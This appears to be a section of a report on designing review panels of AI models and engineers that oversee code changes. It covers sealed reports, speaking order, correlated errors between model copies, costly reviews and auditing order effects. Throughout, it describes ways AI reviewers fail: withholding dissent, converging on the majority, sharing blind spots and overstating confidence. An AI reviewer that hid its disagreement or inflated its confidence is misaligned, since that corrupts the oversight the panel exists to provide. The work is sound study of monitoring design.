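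Whether discussion helps depends partly on whether members say what they think. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model agents that each have a private answer and a public one. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. When agents state their own answers, seeing others disagree can make them reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this corrects wrong answers. If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

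1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The minority grows only if c, the fraction of the time agents hold back, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 55%. In the first round, the minority grows by 16% if agents hold back 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% if they do so 70% of the time.

In tasks where agents had to pool private clues, nine language models behaved broadly as the theoretical model predicts. The further withholding rose above the threshold, the less discussion helped. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. However, requiring agents to always state their private answers helped only one of four models, because the others already did so.

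Models that reason before answering were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer, and discussion helped them more when reasoning was switched off. These results are a poor reason to switch reasoning off in an oversight panel, where it may improve the sealed reports.

The organiser should ask for honest disagreement, not consensus. IDEA panels follow the same rule to keep peer pressure from distorting individual judgments, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. The suggested limit of one or two rounds of discussion is inferred from longer debates. In the study by Batra and colleagues, three copies of a model were together worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, on questions where they had first disagreed. Copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

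### Final votes

Mansuri and colleagues measured private answers by asking each agent separately and telling it that nobody would see the reply. A panel can collect its final votes in the same way. If a member's private vote differs from their last public statement, the discussion did not reveal their dissent.

The decision maker needs the sealed reports as well, because a unanimous final vote may only mean that the majority prevailed. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, 73–83% of the groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer. If the final votes and the sealed reports favour different verdicts, the decision maker should ask what new evidence came up in the discussion, and follow the sealed reports if there was none. This rule is an inference with a partial precedent. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), two people checked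 the output of AI agents without seeing each other's labels, and a third settled their 604 disagreements after reading both sets of reasons.

### Review panels already in use

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that starts up to seven AI reviewers at once, each in its own session with its own subject, such as security or performance. A coordinating model then reads their findings, removes duplicates, checks doubtful ones against the code and decides whether to block the change. In its first month, the system completed 131,246 reviews, at a median cost of $0.98 and a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Separate reviews are therefore cheap and fast enough for routine use, but these figures don't show how many faults the reviewers miss.

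In such systems, people usually review work after the AI does. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool at GA technologies that reports possible problems to the developer before human review begins. At LinkedIn, agents check one another's work before any person sees it, and people approve the final code, according to a conference notice from the software company Orkes (2026). This order saves reviewers time, but their opinions are no longer independent of the AI's. A company could keep some independence by having engineers review a random sample of changes before the AI does.

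Research teams sometimes take more care. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two people independently inspected each test task, and a new AI session, given only the tasks and the review rules, also reviewed it. None of these reports compares its speaking rule with another.

### A panel of two copies, a stronger model and an engineer

Suppose a panel consists of two copies of a cheap model that are each right 70% of the time, a stronger model that is right 85% of the time, and an engineer who is right 80% of the time. Half of the changes they review are unsafe. In 80% of cases the two copies rely on the same clue and are right or wrong together, and in the other 20% they judge independently.

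The correlation between the copies' errors is then 0.8. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the correlation should be higher still between two copies with the same prompt. The example ignores any correlation among the errors of the cheap model, the stronger model and the engineer, so it makes the panel look somewhat better than it would be.

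Both copies are right in 65.8% of cases (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 49%) and both are wrong in 25.8%, so their agreement multiplies the odds that their verdict is right by 2.55. One copy alone would multiply the odds by 2.33, so the second adds very little. Two independent reviewers of the same quality who agreed would multiply them by 5.44. The engineer's signal multiplies the odds by 4, and the stronger model's by 5.67.

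In the table, the members who speak in turn each state their best guess, and a decision maker weighs what they say. The last column shows the results if the stronger model is slightly less accurate.

| Procedure | Copies discounted correctly | Copies treated as independent | Treated as independent, stronger model right 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports, weighed by strength | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
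| Sealed reports, votes counted, coin toss for ties | 88.3% (copies share one vote) | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Engineer, stronger model, copies | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Copies, engineer, stronger model | 88.5% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| Stronger model, engineer, copies | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% |

Giving each copy its own vote lowers accuracy by about eight points. In 19.5% of cases, the copies agree with each other but disagree with both the engineer and the stronger model. This ties the vote, even though the engineer and the stronger model are right nine times out of ten.

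If the copies speak first and everyone treats them as independent, their agreement outweighs the engineer's signal (5.44 against 4), so she repeats their verdict. The stronger model, which is right 85% of the time, has a signal just strong enough to contradict them. If it were right 84% of the time, its signal would have a weight of 5.25, so it would repeat their verdict too, and the whole panel would follow the cheap model whenever the copies agreed.

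The best order for this panel is the engineer, then the stronger model, then the copies. In this order, the copies can change the verdict only when the engineer and the stronger model disagree, and treating the copies as independent does no harm. The engineer also gives her opinion before hearing any AI.

A decision maker who weighs sealed reports by strength will reach the right verdict even if she overrates the copies, but she will be too confident in it. When all four reviewers approve a change, the chance that it is unsafe is 1.7%, but she will put it at 0.8% if she treats the copies as independent. Better weighting can only partly correct for shared errors. Kohli found that established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that nine AI judges lost because their errors coincided. A different kind of reviewer is therefore likely to be more useful than a third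 copy.

### Unequal expertise and fixed orders

If the stronger model in the example were right 95% of the time, its signal would outweigh the other three combined (19 against 10.2) and decide the outcome. The others would then be more useful looking for specific faults that someone can check, as Cloudflare's specialised reviewers do.

A fixed order makes sense when a panel must decide in a live meeting, or when one reviewer needs another's work before starting. An organiser who knows the members' accuracy can calculate the result for every possible order. A panel of four has only 24. She should then change each accuracy by a few points and choose an order that still does well, because the example shows how much a single point can matter. The modified anti-seniority rule is a shortcut when it sets aside only one member.

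This method is based on theory and assumes that a decision maker weighs the statements. If the majority decides, the strongest member should speak early, which both theory and the language-model debates support. If nobody knows who is strongest, the organiser can randomise the order for each case.

### A lopsided prior

Most proposed changes are probably safe. If 95% are, the starting odds of 19 to 1 outweigh any one member's signal in the example, so all four members would report "safe" every time. Yet if all four had found signs of a fault, the change would have a 75% chance of being unsafe.

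The organiser should ask each reviewer which way their evidence points and how strongly, then add the prior herself. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) separates the tasks in a similar way. Its AI reviewers estimate only the probability that a code change will fail, and are not told the usual failure rate, how serious a mistake would be or the threshold for action. Reviewers may still assume a failure rate, so the organiser needs to check their estimates against past cases.

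The cost of mistakes then sets the threshold for blocking a change:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault)

If a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should block any change with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the engineer and the stronger model find signs of a fault and the copies don't, the chance that the change is unsafe is 32%, so the panel should block it even though it is probably safe.

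### Reviewers who cost too much to ask every time

The simplest way to save money is to match the size of the panel to the risk. Cloudflare uses two agents for changes of up to ten lines and at least seven for large changes or any that touch security-sensitive files. Its average cost per review ranges from $0.20 to $1.68.

An organiser can also ask reviewers one at a time and stop when the answer is clear enough. In *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, Gershkov and Szentes study members who share a goal but must each spend effort to gather information. They show that the best procedure is for the organiser to ask members one at a time in random order, without telling them their position or what others have reported. A reviewer who knew the verdict was nearly settled would have less reason to do the work.

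For example, the organiser could collect sealed reports one by one from the five equal reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. If she stops when three agree, she needs 3.9 reports on average and loses no accuracy (83.7%). If she stops as soon as one verdict leads by two, she needs 3.0 reports on average and the panel is right 81.9% of the time, the same as five reviewers who speak in turn and herd.

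*An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly* (Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2015) recommends starting with the members who are easiest to consult and requiring a smaller lead as fewer members remain. It also counts silence as a vote for a default option. The voters in the paper differ in their preferences rather than their information, so the result applies only loosely to oversight panels. A panel that counts silence this way should make "do not merge" the default, so that a reviewer's silence can't let a dangerous change through.

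### Urgent decisions

When time is short, the panel can skip the discussion and decide on the sealed reports. If the language-model results apply to the panel, this lowers accuracy by about one point. Cloudflare gives most of its reviewers five minutes each and ends the round after 25 minutes, so one slow reviewer can't hold up the rest.

Some emergencies leave no time even for that. At Cloudflare, an engineer can comment "break glass" to force approval, which engineers did for 0.6% of merge requests in the system's first month. This suits an urgent repair, but approving a change can also be the dangerous choice. A safer general rule is to take the action the company can most easily undo and complete the full review afterwards.

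### One round of waiting

A two-round vote like the one Schmieter analyses can replace confidence scores when members share a goal and know how good their evidence is, but can't or won't express it as a number. Anyone who waits in the first round should record a "pass".

Members need to know in advance how sure they should be before voting early. A member who passes should also include brief notes, so that the organiser can tell whether they found only weak evidence or haven't opened the file.

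The deadline for the first round should be near. In the model of joint projects in *Delay and deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014), members who have made no progress leave the work to others when the deadline is far away. Close to the deadline, members who have succeeded hide their success so that their partners keep working. A reviewer who has found a fault might likewise keep quiet so that her colleagues keep searching. An earlier version, *Time to Decide* (2011), found that such delays can arise even when everyone wants the same thing.

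Support for this exception comes entirely from theory, so sealed reports should remain the default.

### Auditing the speaking order

An organiser can find out whether speaking order affects her panel by randomising it. She chooses two orders, such as the engineer first and the engineer last, and a computer picks one for each case after members submit their sealed reports. To measure the engineer's influence under each order, she looks at the cases where the sealed verdicts differed and compares how often the panel adopted the engineer's. To compare accuracy, she also needs the right answers, which she can get from later events or by planting known faults. She should analyse each case under the order the computer assigned, even if someone spoke out of turn.

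The number of cases she needs depends on the size of the effect. If an outcome occurs with probability p₁ under one order and p₂ under the other, and each order gets n cases, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. For a result to count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

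n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula gives about 72 disagreements per order to detect the shift in the strong model's influence in *When Order Matters* (79.8% speaking first, 58.8% speaking last). That is roughly 160 cases per order if 45% of cases count towards influence, as in that paper. Detecting the shift in accuracy (68.8% versus 66.4%) would take about 6,200 cases per order. A panel that handles 20 cases a week would need 16 weeks to detect the shift in influence and 12 years to detect the shift in accuracy.

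Detecting an effect on accuracy takes many more cases than detecting one on influence because the difference is about a ninth as large, and the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. The number needed for influence also varies a lot by subject. Based on the SuperGPQA figures, 25 disagreements per order would be enough, while the algebra problems would need over 400. Order probably matters less when members have already submitted sealed reports, as the ICML trial suggests, so its effect would take more cases to detect. A shift in influence from 67.5% to 72.5%, for example, would take about 1,300 disagreements per order.

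A panel of only AI models can judge each case twice, once in each speaking order, using fresh sessions. Only the cases where exactly one of the two runs is right then count in the comparison. If those make up 10% of cases, about 1,400 cases in total are enough to detect the same 2.35-point difference in accuracy. People can't judge a case afresh a second time, so a panel that includes them needs separate cases for each order.

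Each case should count once in the analysis, however many reviewers voted on it. Hossain and colleagues give an example with 1,000 votes from ten AI judges on 100 pairs of answers. Treating every vote as independent gives a result of 2.03 standard errors, above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but counting each pair once gives only 1.52.

A shift in influence shows that order matters, but not which order is better. The organiser can keep randomising the order or rely more on the sealed reports until she has enough cases to compare accuracy.

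### Signs that a panel is failing

Early unanimity is a warning sign when members who disagreed in their sealed reports all agree after a round of discussion and nobody can name the evidence that changed their minds. Some convergence is normal even without influence. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, agents working alone lost 44% of the variation in their opinions over repeated rounds. An organiser should therefore compare her AI reviewers with copies that reconsider alone. In that study, prompts meant to keep agents' opinions different mostly delayed the loss by about one round, so ending the discussion sooner is probably a better remedy. If the sealed reports are nearly always unanimous, the reviewers may share a blind spot, which planted faults can reveal.

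If most members pass in the first round and then follow the first person who votes, the organiser can check their notes to find out why. If the notes contain evidence that met the agreed standard for voting early, the members were holding back, and the organiser can bring the deadline forward or pick one member at random to vote first. If the notes are empty, members are leaving the work to one another, and the simplest solution is to go back to sealed reports from everyone.

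If confident members speak first or count for more, everyone has a reason to overstate their confidence. When that happens, stated confidence rises but accuracy doesn't. For example, a reviewer who claims 90% confidence in each of 100 independent cases should be right in about 90 of them, with a standard error of 3, so a score of 80 is very unlikely to be bad luck. If a panel finds this kind of overconfidence, it should base speaking turns and voting weights on members' past accuracy, which they can't raise just by sounding sure.
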